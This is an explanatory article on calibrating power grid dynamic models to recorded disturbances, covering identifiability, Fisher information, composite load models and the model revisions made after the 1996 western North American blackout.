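# Calibrating Power Grid Models to Past Disturbances and Predicting New Ones

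## What is a grid model, and what does calibrating it to a disturbance involve?

A dynamic model of a power grid is a set of equations that predicts how voltages, power flows and frequency change in the seconds after a disturbance, such as a short circuit or the sudden loss of a power station. Grid operators cannot black out a region as an experiment, so they rely on such models to decide how much power a line may carry, where to build new lines and how to set protective equipment. To test a model, engineers simulate a past disturbance and compare the simulated curves with the measured ones. They calibrate the model by adjusting it until the curves agree, and validate it by judging whether the agreement is good enough for a stated use.

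### The seconds after a disturbance

When a large power station trips (disconnects without warning), consumers keep drawing the same power. At first, the missing energy comes from the spinning rotors of the remaining generators, which slow down. The grid's frequency (normally 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe) falls with them. Over the next few seconds, governors, the controllers that regulate turbine speed, open valves to raise the mechanical power, which stops the fall. Slower controls then bring the frequency back to normal over several minutes.

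A fault, such as a short circuit after lightning hits a line, first makes the nearby voltage collapse. Generators in the area cannot deliver their power, so they speed up, and protection relays open circuit breakers to disconnect the damaged line, often within a tenth of a second. The generators then swing against one another like weights joined by springs. *Advanced Model Validation and Calibration using Synchrophasors* (Wang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the frequency of these swings as 0.1 to 2 hertz. They normally die away, but in August 1996 they grew in the western United States, and the blackout that followed affected more than seven million people. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) compares a recording of the event with a simulation of the same conditions, in which the swings fade and the grid recovers.

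### What a dynamic model contains

Most models used for whole grids have the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x, y, p), \qquad 0 = g(x, y, p).$$

The states $x$ are the rotor angles and speeds, magnetic fluxes, and internal variables of controllers, through which the grid's past affects its later behavior. The second equation describes the network, using Kirchhoff's laws to find the voltages and currents $y$ at each instant. The parameters $p$ are fixed numbers such as reactances, controller gains and time constants.

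One equation in $f$ describes a generator's speed $\omega$, as a fraction of its normal speed. It is roughly $2H\dot{\omega} = P_m - P_e$, where $P_m$ is the mechanical power coming in, $P_e$ is the electrical power going out and $H$ is the inertia constant in seconds. If a machine with $H = 4$ suddenly has to deliver a tenth of its rating more than its turbine supplies, its frequency starts to fall at 0.75 hertz per second on a 60-hertz grid. If the model has the wrong $H$, the simulated frequency falls at the wrong rate. Even a small plant has many such parameters. The test plant that Wang and colleagues use has 24, with one generator, a simple exciter (the device that feeds the rotor's magnetising current) and a governor.

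Some grid equipment also acts only when a threshold is crossed. A limiter caps the exciter's output once the rotor current has been too high for too long. A relay trips a line or a plant if voltage or frequency leaves a set band for a set time. In a simulation these are if-then rules that switch $f$ and $g$ from one form to another. The threshold settings don't affect the curves unless a disturbance crosses them, so a recording of a mild event holds almost no information about them. Engineers can test limiters deliberately, but NERC's *Power Plant Model Verification and Testing for Synchronous Machines* (2018), a guideline from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, puts those tests in an appendix on specialised testing.

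Phasor simulation, also called RMS simulation, describes each voltage and current by a slowly changing magnitude and angle and assumes that the network settles instantly. Planners typically use it to simulate 30 to 60 seconds of grid time in steps of about 4 milliseconds. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation computes the waveforms themselves, with differential equations for the lines, so it can show fast interactions between the network and power electronics. EMT simulation needs far more computing than phasor simulation, which is why many system operators still use phasor models, according to *Comparative Assessment of Frequency Scans using EMT and RMS Models* (2026).

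The choice between a phasor model and an EMT model limits which failures a simulation can show. In *Limitations of RMS-based Stability Assessment of Converter-based Grids*, Jane-Soneira, Stanojev and colleagues (2026) modelled a small industrial grid with a wind turbine both ways. The grid was stable in the phasor analysis, but the EMT simulation showed a growing oscillation at about 3.4 kilohertz. This is one simulated case without field measurements, but the reason for the disagreement is general. The phasor model has no equations for the fast network behaviour, so no choice of parameters can make it reproduce that behaviour.

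### From a recording to a calibrated model

Calibration starts with measurements from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report voltage, current, frequency and phase angle with synchronised time stamps, typically 30 to 60 times a second. A control room's ordinary telemetry arrives every few seconds, which is too slow to show a swing. Digital fault recorders capture finer detail, but only when a nearby event is strong enough to trigger them. A newer NERC standard, PRC-028-1, now requires comparable records from inverter-based resources, which are the solar, wind and battery plants that connect through power electronics.

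Next, engineers have to reconstruct the state of the grid just before the disturbance: which generators were running and at what output, how much power consumers were drawing, and which breakers were open. A mistake here makes the simulated curves differ from the recorded ones even if the parameters are right, and a later fitting step may wrongly adjust the parameters to compensate. *Causal Discovery for Resiliency-Prioritized Transmission Expansion Planning in Power Systems* (2026) addresses part of this problem by accepting its model for a given network layout only after checking it against PMU records from periods with the same breaker positions.

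Then the engineers run the simulation and plot its output over the recording. NERC advises against a numerical pass mark and leaves the decision to engineering judgement. Wang and colleagues describe ways to make the comparison more systematic. One method filters the response into a slow part, which comes from the governor, and a faster oscillating part. It scores the slow part on delay, peak, rise time and final value, and the oscillation on size, damping and phase. Scoring the parts separately helps because the average error over 30 seconds can be small even when the damping is badly wrong.

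If the curves disagree, engineers should rule out other causes before adjusting the parameters. Zhao, Netto and colleagues (2020), in *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation*, begin by checking for plain errors: values outside any normal range, swapped limits, or a controller marked as on when it was off. The plant itself may also be faulty. In 2009 engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Pacific Northwest, noticed that the Grand Coulee hydropower generators had responded to an oscillation differently from their model. The operator confirmed that a stabiliser at the plant had stopped working and caused the difference. Fitting the model to that recording would have made it reproduce the fault rather than the plant's normal behaviour.

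For a real parameter error, the engineers rerun the simulation with each parameter nudged in turn and see how far the curves move. They keep the few parameters with strong and distinct effects and leave the others at their earlier values, because the recording cannot determine them (the problem of identifiability). They then look for the values that minimise a sum of squared errors, for example

$$J(p) = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} \Big[ w_P\big(P_k^{\text{meas}}(t) - P_k(p,t)\big)^2 + w_Q\big(Q_k^{\text{meas}}(t) - Q_k(p,t)\big)^2 \Big],$$

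where $k$ runs over the recorded events, $P$ is active power, $Q$ is reactive power (the part that sustains voltage and does no net work) and the weights $w$ set how much each counts. Physical limits on $p$ keep the search within reason. An alternative, the Kalman filter, treats the parameters as extra states and corrects them sample by sample. The landscape of $J$ usually has several valleys, so the answer can depend on where the search begins. Wang and colleagues warn that fitting without engineering guidance tends to overfit, and that the resulting values may even make the model unstable under other operating conditions.

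The last step is to test the new parameters on disturbances that were not used in the fitting. If the model fails this test, Zhao and colleagues have the engineer start over. That is sensible, but an event that has prompted retuning is no longer held out, so the next test needs an unused one.

Wang and colleagues simulated 39 line faults on a standard four-generator test grid, picked ten that covered the variety, and used all ten at once to calibrate the five most identifiable of a plant's 24 parameters. The power curves then matched better across the whole set, and four of the five parameters ended close to their true values. The fifth, a reactance with a true value of 1.70, moved from 1.80 to 1.58, slightly further from the truth than where it started. This test was easier than calibrating a model of a real plant, because the "measurements" came from the same kind of model that was being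 fitted. With a real plant, the model's equations may have the wrong structure.

### Playback at a single plant

When an engineer simulates a whole grid, an error in any part of the model can spoil the comparison with measurements throughout the grid. Playback avoids this by simulating one plant on its own. The engineer replaces everything beyond the plant's connection point with a voltage source that follows the voltage and frequency a PMU recorded there. The simulation computes the plant's active and reactive power, which the engineer compares with the measured values. The plant keeps running and earning money throughout.

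Silverstein and colleagues report that, in Bonneville's experience, 60 to 70 percent of the models that plant owners supplied did not accurately predict what PMUs recorded in real disturbances.

Playback cannot test how the plant interacts with the grid, because the simulation keeps the voltage at its recorded values whatever the model does. On the real grid, a plant that supplies too little reactive power lowers its own voltage, and its controls and those of neighbouring plants react. In playback, the recorded voltage already includes the effect of the real plant's correct behaviour, so it does not fall when the model supplies too little reactive power.

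A simplified linear calculation shows how much this can hide. Let the real plant draw a current $I = GV$ and let the voltage at its terminals be $V = D - ZI$, where $D$ is the disturbance arriving from elsewhere and $Z$ is the grid's impedance. A model $\hat{G}$ under playback makes a current error $e = (\hat{G} - G)V$, and the matter ends there. In a simulation of the whole grid the wrong current shifts the voltage, which shifts the current again, and the voltage error comes to

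$$\hat{V} - V = -\frac{Z}{1 + Z\hat{G}}\, e.$$

On a strong grid, $Z$ is small and so is the error. On a weak grid, the denominator can come close to zero near a frequency at which the plant and grid almost sustain an oscillation between them. For example, if $Z = 0.5$ and the denominator has magnitude 0.1 in normalised units, a current error of 0.01, which would look excellent in playback, becomes a voltage error of 0.05. Whether such an oscillation fades or grows depends on both the plant and the grid, but playback includes only the plant.

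At the *Model Validation Technical Workshop* (2013) of NASPI, a North American forum for PMU users, Dmitry Kosterev of Bonneville pointed out that the grid as a whole may not behave like the sum of its parts in a disturbance, and that system modelling lagged behind the modelling of single plants. Engineers can find a wrongly modelled interaction between those parts only by simulating the whole grid and comparing the result with a recorded event, and only if the event triggered that interaction.

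### What "validated" can mean

When engineers call a model validated, they may be making any of several claims, some much stronger than others. The weakest is that the model fits a particular event. On 4 July 2012 Arizona lost 1,700 megawatts of generation, and the model of the western grid did not closely reproduce either the frequency or the extra flow on a major transmission path. Engineers recalibrated the governor data with PMU measurements, simulated the same event again and got a better match. That match alone shows only that some setting of the governors can reproduce the event.

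A stronger claim is that the model predicts further events of the same kind. Bonneville built its model of the 1,100-megawatt Columbia nuclear plant from four disturbances, then verified and recalibrated it with ten later ones. Each later disturbance tested the model's predictions when engineers first simulated it, before any retuning. A record like this supports confidence in the model's prediction of the next routine disturbance, provided the plant and its surroundings stay much the same.

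The strongest claim for a calibrated model is that it can predict kinds of events that were not used to fit it. Wang and colleagues do not claim this for their method. They expect calibrated parameters to hold for new events that resemble the ones used in fitting, and they say the approach could fail on a "characteristically unique event" when the library of recordings is small. Inverter-based plants are an example of this difficulty. According to *Model Verification for Inverter-Based Resources for Improved Bulk Power System Reliability*, the usual verification activities, including staged tests, do not trigger the plants' response to a large disturbance. A model can therefore pass all of them even though nobody has compared its behaviour in a deep voltage dip with the real plant's.

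NERC's *Model Usability and Accuracy Testing for MOD-026-1 and MOD-027-1* also defines "usable", a weaker label than any of these claims. A usable model starts without error, stays practically still when there is no disturbance, and shows oscillations that die out after a disturbance in an otherwise stable simulation. A model can meet these conditions without matching any recording.

Researchers on guaranteed-safe AI hope to prove that a controller is safe, and for this they need a model that is accurate for new kinds of event. The proof covers every situation the model allows, including many that no grid has recorded, and these are often the situations where operators most want a guarantee. If the model is wrong about them, the controller may cause a blackout even if the proof contains no mistake.

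## Why can models that disagree fit the same recording?

A recording of a disturbance contains limited information about the grid, so several sets of parameters, and sometimes several different models, can reproduce its curves to within instrument error. This is a problem because those models often predict different responses to other disturbances.

### An example with a governor limit

An imaginary 50-hertz grid loses 1 gigawatt (GW) of generation, and its frequency settles 0.1 hertz lower. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example ignores the first seconds, before the frequency settles. Governors raise the output of the remaining turbines by 9 GW for every hertz the frequency falls. Consumers' motors also slow down and draw less power, which reduces demand by 1 GW per hertz. After a fall of 0.1 hertz, the governors supply an extra 0.9 GW and demand has dropped by 0.1 GW, which together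 cover the loss.

Model A contains only these two numbers. Model B contains the same numbers but also limits its governors to adding 1.2 GW, the point at which the turbines run at full output. In the recorded event the governors added only 0.9 GW, so the limit made no difference. Both models give a fall of exactly 0.1 hertz and fit the recording perfectly.

Suppose the grid later loses 2.5 GW. Model A predicts a fall of 2.5/(9 + 1) = 0.25 hertz, to 49.75 hertz. In model B, the governors stop at 1.2 GW, and lower consumption has to cover the other 1.3 GW. At 1 GW per hertz, that takes a fall of 1.3 hertz, to 48.7 hertz. Relays in Great Britain start automatically disconnecting consumers at 48.8 hertz, according to an undated technical document from National Grid ESO, the British grid's former operator. Model B therefore predicts power cuts after a loss that, according to model A, few consumers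 would notice.

An engineer would quickly notice that model A omits the turbine's output limit, since every turbine has one. A similar omission is much harder to spot in a load model with 200 parameters.

### Misfit, sensitivity and Fisher information

Engineers can calculate in advance which parameters a recording will determine. Let $d_i$ be the recorded samples and $m_i(p)$ the values that the model gives for them with parameters $p$. The usual assumption is that each sample equals the model's value plus a random measurement error of standard deviation $\sigma$. The least-squares misfit is then

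$$J(p) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(d_i - m_i(p)\big)^2,$$

which is the calibration formula given earlier with equal weights for all samples. The sensitivity $S_{ij} = \partial m_i/\partial p_j$ is the amount by which sample $i$ moves when parameter $j$ changes slightly. If the engineers have found a good fit $\hat p$ and then shift the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, the misfit grows by approximately

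$$J(\hat p + \delta) - J(\hat p) \approx \delta^{\mathsf T} F\,\delta, \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,S^{\mathsf T} S.$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Each of its eigenvectors is a combination of parameters, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move along it. The recording determines each combination with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is close to zero, engineers can move the parameters a long way along that combination with almost no change in the curves.

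In the governor example, let $K_g$ be the governor response, $K_l$ the load response and $L$ the limit. While the governors stay below the limit, the frequency falls by $\Delta P/(K_g + K_l)$, where $\Delta P$ is the lost power. For a loss of 1 GW, raising either $K_g$ or $K_l$ by 1 GW per hertz makes the fall about 0.01 hertz smaller, and changing $L$ does nothing. The matrix for $(K_g, K_l, L)$ is

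$$F = \frac{10^{-4}}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0\\ 1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Only one of the matrix's three eigenvalues is above zero, and it corresponds to the sum $K_g + K_l$. If the frequency measurement is accurate to 0.001 hertz, the engineers know this sum to within about 0.1 GW per hertz.

One of the two zero eigenvalues corresponds to the split between governors and load. A model with 8 GW per hertz from the governors and 2 from the load fits the recording just as well as one with 9 and 1. The split matters a great deal, however, once the governors reach their limit. If that limit is 1.2 GW, a loss of 2.5 GW lowers the frequency by 1.3 hertz in the model with a load response of 1 GW per hertz, but by 0.65 hertz in the model with 2, where the British relays would not act. Engineers can determine the split by recording both the generators' output and the frequency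 during the same event.

The other zero corresponds to the limit $L$, and an extra instrument wouldn't remove it. The governors never reached the limit, so no measurement during the event could have depended on its value. Recording a hundred similar events of the same size would multiply $F$ by 100 and make the estimate of $K_g + K_l$ ten times as precise, but the zero for $L$ would remain.

Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*, distinguish two reasons why data may not determine a model's parameters. A model is structurally unidentifiable if some change in its parameters leaves the output exactly the same, so even perfect measurements could not determine them. It is practically unidentifiable if the output does change, but too little to be distinguished from measurement error. Better instruments or more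 recordings can solve the practical problem.

Calibration software may hide both problems, because it often adds a term to the misfit that penalises parameters for moving away from their earlier values. Attia, Maldonado and colleagues (2023), in *Centralized calibration of power system dynamic models using variational data assimilation*, calibrate load models in this way. If $\Gamma_0$ is the covariance matrix that describes the assumed uncertainty before calibration, the uncertainty afterwards is roughly

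$$\Gamma = \big(F + \Gamma_0^{-1}\big)^{-1}.$$

If a parameter has zero sensitivity and the engineers treat it as independent of the others, this formula returns the uncertainty they initially assumed for it. The software still prints a value and an error bar for the parameter, but both come from the engineers' assumptions.

Error bars on a prediction can mislead too. If the engineers calculate the uncertainty of model A's forecast from the sensitivities alone, a governor limit adds nothing to the error bars, because that forecast doesn't depend on a limit. Attia and colleagues instead draw many parameter sets from the estimated distribution and simulate each one. In the governor example, this would reveal the fall to 48.7 hertz, provided that the engineers had included the limit in the model and considered 1.2 GW a possible value for it.

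### Parameter combinations that recordings leave open

Detailed generator models can also fit the same events with different parameter values. Lesieutre (2013), in *Model Re-Validation/Invalidation and Calibration using PMU Disturbance Data*, calibrated a plant model on simulated events and obtained a fit with a voltage-regulator gain of 443, 400 or 250. One of the alternative parameter sets in his slides has an inertia constant of 3.62 seconds instead of the original 4.42, and several other values differ too. With the lower inertia, the generator's speed would fall about 22 percent faster for the same shortage of power. Lesieutre concluded that engineers still have to judge which parameters to adjust and by how much.

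Evangelou and colleagues studied this question systematically for one generator connected to a grid so large that its voltage stays constant. They varied eleven parameters and looked at the response between three and five seconds after a disturbance, assuming that instruments recorded all six of the generator's state variables. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix were spread fairly evenly over about eleven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such models "sloppy". With a cut-off at 0.01, the recording determined about six of the eleven parameters. It determined the inertia constant $H$ and the damping $D$ least well, which is surprising because they govern how the rotor swings, the most familiar part of a generator's response.

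*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (Kumar, Parimi and colleagues, 2026) gave the explanation two years later. It compares the rotor to a weight that a spring holds in place on a slowly sliding sled. The sled represents the generator's slowly changing magnetic fluxes. A disturbance makes the weight rock back and forth in a way that depends on its mass. Once the rocking stops, the weight moves with the sled, whatever its mass. The rotor swings at about 2.5 hertz, and the swing dies out within roughly a second. By the third second it has shrunk to about three millionths of its original size, so a recording that starts then contains almost no trace of the rotor's inertia.

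The swing does have one lasting effect, a slight shift in the fluxes. But changing other parameters, such as the reactances, can produce almost the same shift. When Kumar and colleagues let seven of these other parameters vary, the information about $H$ dropped from $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$.

Evangelou and colleagues suggested using either a disturbance that pushes the rotor further from its normal speed or one that moves the generator to a new operating point. According to the later analysis, neither makes $H$ or $D$ identifiable from data between the third and fifth seconds. Starting the recording earlier works much better. With the accuracy of real PMUs, data from that later window determine five parameters, while data from the first two seconds determine nine, and $H$ becomes the most precisely known, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percent. Damping is still not quite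 identifiable unless the disturbance is larger and the frequency measurement stays accurate.

These counts are upper limits. They apply to one machine at one operating point, and Kumar and colleagues assume that engineers can measure voltages inside the generator, which PMUs don't record. The researchers also treat the errors of successive samples as independent, although real PMU errors are correlated over time.

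The manifold boundary approximation method shows how different a model can be and still fit. It moves the parameters in the direction that changes the output least until one of them reaches a limit such as zero, removes that parameter from the equations, and repeats the process. Transtrum, Sarić and Stanković applied it to grid models in *Measurement-directed reduction of dynamic models in power systems* (2017), which the survey *Information geometry for multiparameter models* (2021) cites. In the study by Evangelou and colleagues, which Transtrum and Stanković co-authored, the method removed damping first, then inertia, then three more parameters. The remaining six-parameter model matched four of the generator's six variables to within a few percent on average, and the other two to within about 10 percent.

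In this reduced model, the rotor has no inertia. The generator's electrical output equals its mechanical input at every moment, so the rotor cannot swing. The model is reasonable for the late, slow part of the response but would be useless for predicting whether the generator survives the first second after a fault.

Models of newer equipment have even more parameters that the data cannot determine. Planners represent the many small solar and battery systems in a district with a single model called DER_A, which has ten state variables and 48 parameters. Odunlami and Netto (2025), in *Observability and Parameter Estimation of a Generic Model*, show that the usual measurements cannot determine all 48. Their method identifies which parameters engineers can estimate for a given set of control modes and instruments. They also find that power measurements reveal more than current measurements do.

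Odunlami and Netto also found that, in the cases they examined, both edges of the voltage deadband, the range of voltages within which the controller does not react, are on the borderline of what the measurements can determine. This explains why another group, which had earlier calibrated part of the model, got an unreasonable value for one edge.

### Thresholds that the event never reached

A relay's threshold, like the governor limit, has no effect on the simulated curves unless a disturbance crosses it. For example, if the lowest voltage in a recorded event was 85 percent of normal, two models that differ only in whether a load disconnects at 80 percent or 50 percent produce identical curves.

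Such an event still bounds the threshold. Since the load stayed connected at 85 percent, the threshold must be below that, unless the dip was too short for the relay to act. Similarly, the loss of 1 GW in the governor example shows that the limit is at least 0.9 GW. The Fisher matrix describes only small changes around one set of values, so engineers have to add these bounds separately.

Even after an event has crossed a threshold, engineers may not be able to work out its value. Odunlami and Netto (2026), in *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers*, analyse a model that NERC recommends for the way data centres drop off the grid and come back. This behaviour can affect a whole region: in July 2026 a single line fault led to the loss of about 3,800 megawatts of load in the Dominion zone of PJM, a large American grid operator. In the model, part of the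 load disconnects at the time

$$t_c = t_\downarrow(V_c) + T_c + T_d,$$

where $t_\downarrow(V_c)$ is the moment when the smoothed voltage falls below the threshold $V_c$. The voltage must stay below the threshold for a time $T_c$, after which a further delay $T_d$ passes before the load switches off. A recording of one disconnection supplies one equation for these three unknowns.

As an invented example, suppose the two delays are combined into one and the smoothed voltage falls by 5 percent of its normal value every 10 milliseconds. The load disconnects 80 milliseconds after the fall begins. A threshold of 80 percent with a delay of 40 milliseconds fits this, because the voltage reaches 80 percent after 40 milliseconds. A threshold of 70 percent with a delay of 20 milliseconds fits equally well, because the voltage reaches 70 percent after 60 milliseconds. But if the voltage dips to 75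 percent for 100 milliseconds in a new disturbance, the load disconnects in the first model and stays connected in the second.

A second recording can distinguish the two models if the voltage falls at a different rate. If it falls by 2 percent every 10 milliseconds, the first model disconnects the load after 140 milliseconds and the second after 170, a difference of nearly two samples on a PMU that reports 60 times a second. Odunlami and Netto prove that one disturbance always leaves a combination of threshold and delay undetermined, and that two disturbances with different voltage slopes determine it. To separate $T_c$ from $T_d$, engineers need a rarer kind of event, in which a second dip arrives while the load is still reconnecting after the first. Odunlami and Netto tested their procedure on synthetic PMU records, so its performance on real data centres is still unknown.

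Thresholds also cause a numerical difficulty. A simulation that advances in fixed steps can switch a load off only at the end of a step. If a small change in the threshold leaves the switching in the same step, the misfit doesn't change. A search program that follows the slope of the misfit would then treat the threshold as having no effect, even though the event crossed it. Odunlami and Netto avoid this by calculating directly how the moment of switching depends on each parameter.

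For DER_A, they had instead replaced the sharp corners of limits and deadbands with smooth curves. This keeps the calculation stable, but a smoothed limit slightly affects the output even when the event stays well below it, so a small part of the output's apparent sensitivity to that limit comes from the approximation.

### Estimating a load model from one fault or three

*Diffusion Model-based Parameter Estimation in Dynamic Power Systems* (Zhu, Torbunov and colleagues, 2024) uses simulations to measure how much these gaps can matter. Its composite load model combines all the consumers behind one connection point into a few groups: three types of industrial and commercial motor, small single-phase motors such as those in home air conditioners, electronic devices, simple static loads, and small local generators. The model has almost 200 parameters, and the researchers chose to estimate the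 30 with the strongest effects. They connected the load to bus 9 of a standard 39-bus test grid and simulated three short circuits.

The "ordinary" fault, at a distant bus, lowered the voltage at the load to 90 percent, and everything stayed connected. A closer fault lowered it to 65 percent, below the 80 percent at which electronic devices in the model begin to trip, and some of them did not reconnect. The last fault, at the load's own connection point, took the voltage to zero for 44 milliseconds. The single-phase motors stalled, meaning they stopped turning and drew far more power than usual.

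To estimate the parameters, the researchers trained a diffusion model on 250,000 simulated cases. The model, a type of neural network also used to generate images, starts from random numbers and removes noise in 200 steps to produce a parameter set that fits the recorded power curves. Each run gives a different set, so the spread of the results shows how loosely the recording constrains the parameters. One version of the network received only the curves from the ordinary fault, and another received the curves from all three faults. The researchers drew 1,000 estimates from each version and used them to simulate the faults again.

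They also tested reinforcement learning, which adjusts the parameters by trial and error, and a network that gives a single answer. In the table below, the parameter error is a percentage of each parameter's allowed range. The other columns give the root-mean-square error of the power curves, with the errors in active and reactive power added together.

| Method | Parameter error | Ordinary fault | Load-tripping fault | Motor-stalling fault |
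|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, one fault (mean) | 18.0% | 0.00101 | 0.0444 | 0.797 |
| Diffusion, one fault (closest fit to the ordinary fault) | 19.8% | 0.0000324 | 0.0781 | 1.06 |
| Diffusion, three faults (mean) | 7.46% | 0.000784 | 0.000861 | 0.00375 |
| Diffusion, three faults (closest fit to the ordinary fault) | 8.99% | 0.0000418 | 0.000344 | 0.00547 |
| Single-answer network | 10.6% | 0.00355 | 0.0221 | 0.643 |
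| Reinforcement learning (mean) | 23.4% | 0.00646 | 0.0244 | 0.121 |

On the ordinary fault, both versions of the diffusion model had errors of about 0.001, so an engineer who saw only those curves would have no reason to prefer either. On the motor-stalling fault, the one-fault version's error was almost 800 times its error on the ordinary fault and more than 200 times the three-fault version's error.

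Of the 1,000 estimates from the ordinary fault, the one that fit its curves most closely had about one-thirtieth of the average error on that fault, but its errors on the other two faults and in the parameters were larger than average. Conversely, reinforcement learning had the poorest fit to the ordinary fault, yet its error on the stalling fault was less than a sixth of the one-fault diffusion model's.

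Zhu and colleagues trace the failures to both kinds of gap in the data. Some parameters compensated for each other, so when the estimated share of single-phase motors went up and the share of electronic devices went down, the curves for the ordinary fault hardly changed. Other parameters, such as the electrical resistance and reactance of a stalled motor, had almost no effect on those curves because no motor stalled in the ordinary fault. Adding the stalling fault made both matter, but their estimates then became strongly correlated, so separating them fully would take still more data.

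The researchers next simulated 160 further faults with random locations and durations: 100 ordinary ones, 50 that tripped electronic load and 10 that stalled motors. The one-fault estimates did about as well on most ordinary faults as on the original, with larger errors in a few. Their errors varied widely on the load-tripping faults and rose sharply on the motor-stalling faults. The three-fault estimates stayed accurate in all three groups.

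This is good evidence that varied recordings are more useful than repeated ones. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of event. The paper describes the test as "out-of-distribution", but each of the 160 faults triggered a type of behaviour already present in the data for the three-fault version. The study used simulated data without measurement noise, and it used the same load model to generate and fit the curves, so it had no model discrepancy (error from wrong or missing equations). Zhu and colleagues list noise and the difference between their model and real loads among the problems to solve before practical use.

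The study also took the thresholds as given. It fixed the voltage at which motors stall at 60 percent, so the network did not have to estimate it along with the other 30 parameters. With a real load, engineers would have to find this value too, and the three faults would not be enough because the motors kept running at 65 percent and stalled at zero. The threshold could be anywhere in between. Two models could therefore fit all three recordings and still disagree about whether the motors stall when the voltage dips to 50 percent.

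## How have models tuned to one event fared in later ones?

After the blackout of 10 August 1996, engineers in western North America adjusted their grid model until it reproduced the recordings. Over the next two decades they compared the model and its successors with later disturbances, and published both the failures and the successes. Some of the 1996 corrections kept working, but others failed in different kinds of event, mostly those for which engineers had little evidence beyond the recordings they were trying to match.

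### Five changes to the model of August 1996

The event began when power lines in the Pacific Northwest sagged into trees. Thirteen generators at the McNary hydropower plant then began tripping one after another because the protection on their exciters malfunctioned. Power swung between the north and south of the grid, and 75 seconds later the lines between Oregon and California disconnected.

Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, entered this sequence of failures into the standard model of the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the region's reliability body. The simulated swings quickly died away, the frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as in the recording, and the voltage did not decline. Power on the Pacific HVDC Intertie, a direct-current line from the Northwest to Southern California, swung with the rest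 of the system during the actual outage but stayed constant in the model.

The three engineers, who worked at Bonneville, made five changes:

1. They modelled the Pacific HVDC Intertie in detail, with all four of its terminals and the controls of its converters. The standard model had two terminals and much simpler controls.
2. They added automatic generation control, a slow central control that orders selected plants to raise their output after a loss. On 10 August it raised output mainly on the upper Columbia River, which put more power on lines that were already under strain. Engineers usually leave it out of dynamic simulations.
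3. They switched off the simulated governors of large steam turbines across the West, since the boilers at such plants may need minutes to respond to a fall in frequency.
4. They added the voltage controls of hydropower plants on the lower Columbia and the limiters on McNary's exciters. They also set several other plants to the control modes in which those plants had run that day.
5. They replaced the simple load model for the Northwest and Canada with a mixture of induction motors and static loads.

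With these changes, the simulated swings followed the recorded ones closely:

| Stage | Recorded frequency and damping | Simulated frequency and damping |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, near 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After plants raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Swings stay the same size at zero damping and grow at negative damping. The recording's damping of −7.62 percent makes each full swing about 1.6 times as large as the one before, and the simulation's −6.35 percent makes it about 1.5 times as large. At these rates, the swings grow by a factor of about 3.5 in the recording and 2.7 in the simulation over the last twelve seconds that the engineers analysed.

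The evidence for the five changes was uneven. The converters, the central control and the voltage controls were real equipment, and engineers could look up how each worked without using the recording. The change to the governors had weaker support. Engineers knew that many steam plants respond slowly, but in the model they switched off the governors of all the large ones, and they justified this partly by how the simulated frequency then matched the recorded one almost exactly.

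The engineers changed the load model last, because the simulated swings were still too well damped after the other four changes. They had a physical reason to add motors, because air conditioners were a large part of the load in the cities that August Saturday, as were irrigation pumps in the countryside. But the paper cites no measurement of motors' share of the load. If one of the earlier changes was slightly wrong, the new load model may have compensated for the error.

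According to NERC's *Power System Model Validation* (2010), operators cut the permitted flow on the California–Oregon Intertie, the main alternating-current link between the two regions, from 4,800 to 3,200 megawatts after the blackouts of 1996. Completing a validation study of the model was one of the conditions for raising the limit again. Reconstructing the state of the grid before the event took nearly a year, and getting a good match took another six months.

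### A motor share fitted to two oscillations

On 4 August 2000 the western grid oscillated again, with little damping but without a blackout. This event could have been a held-out test of the new load assumptions. NERC reports that the engineers needed several changes to reproduce it, most importantly corrections to the data on power system stabilisers, the controllers that damp swings by adjusting a generator's exciter. They then adjusted the share of motors in the load until the north–south swings matched in both 1996 and 2000, so neither event could be used afterwards to test that share.

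*An interim dynamic induction motor model for stability studies in the WSCC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2002) describes the resulting load model, which represented about 20 percent of every load in the western model as a standard induction motor and kept the existing static data for the other 80 percent. The developers designed it mainly for summer peaks with heavy north-to-south flows, but utilities used the 20 percent in all seasons. As the name "interim" suggests, the developers expected to replace it.

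The interim model failed to reproduce fault-induced delayed voltage recovery. In these events, a short circuit lowers the voltage for a fraction of a second, and the compressors of home air conditioners stall. The stalled compressors stay connected and draw a large current, which holds the voltage below 90 percent of normal after the fault clears, so it takes more than two seconds to recover. When engineers simulated such events with the interim model, the voltage recovered instantly.

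Two features of the model explain the failure. Its motors were the three-phase type used in industry, but home air conditioners have single-phase motors, which stall much more easily. The engineers had also attached the motors directly to the high-voltage grid, while real air conditioners sit at the end of local distribution lines, where the voltage is lower still. Changing the 20 percent figure would not have fixed either problem.

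Before 2002, utilities in Southern California, Florida and Atlanta had recorded delayed voltage recovery in the 1980s and 1990s and had built special models of it for their own areas. The two oscillations used to set the motor share in the western model showed how running motors affect damping but gave no information about stalling. In the utilities' models, motors began to stall when the voltage fell to about 60 percent of normal.

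### Why the composite load model did not settle the matter

WSCC's successor, the Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC), formed a task force in 2002 to build a better load model. *Development and Implementation of Composite Load Model in WECC* (Kosterev, Wen and colleagues, 2015) describes its work. The task force started from the models that the utilities in California and Florida had used. It placed the load behind an impedance representing the distribution lines and divided it into much the same equipment groups as the model that Zhu and colleagues later used.

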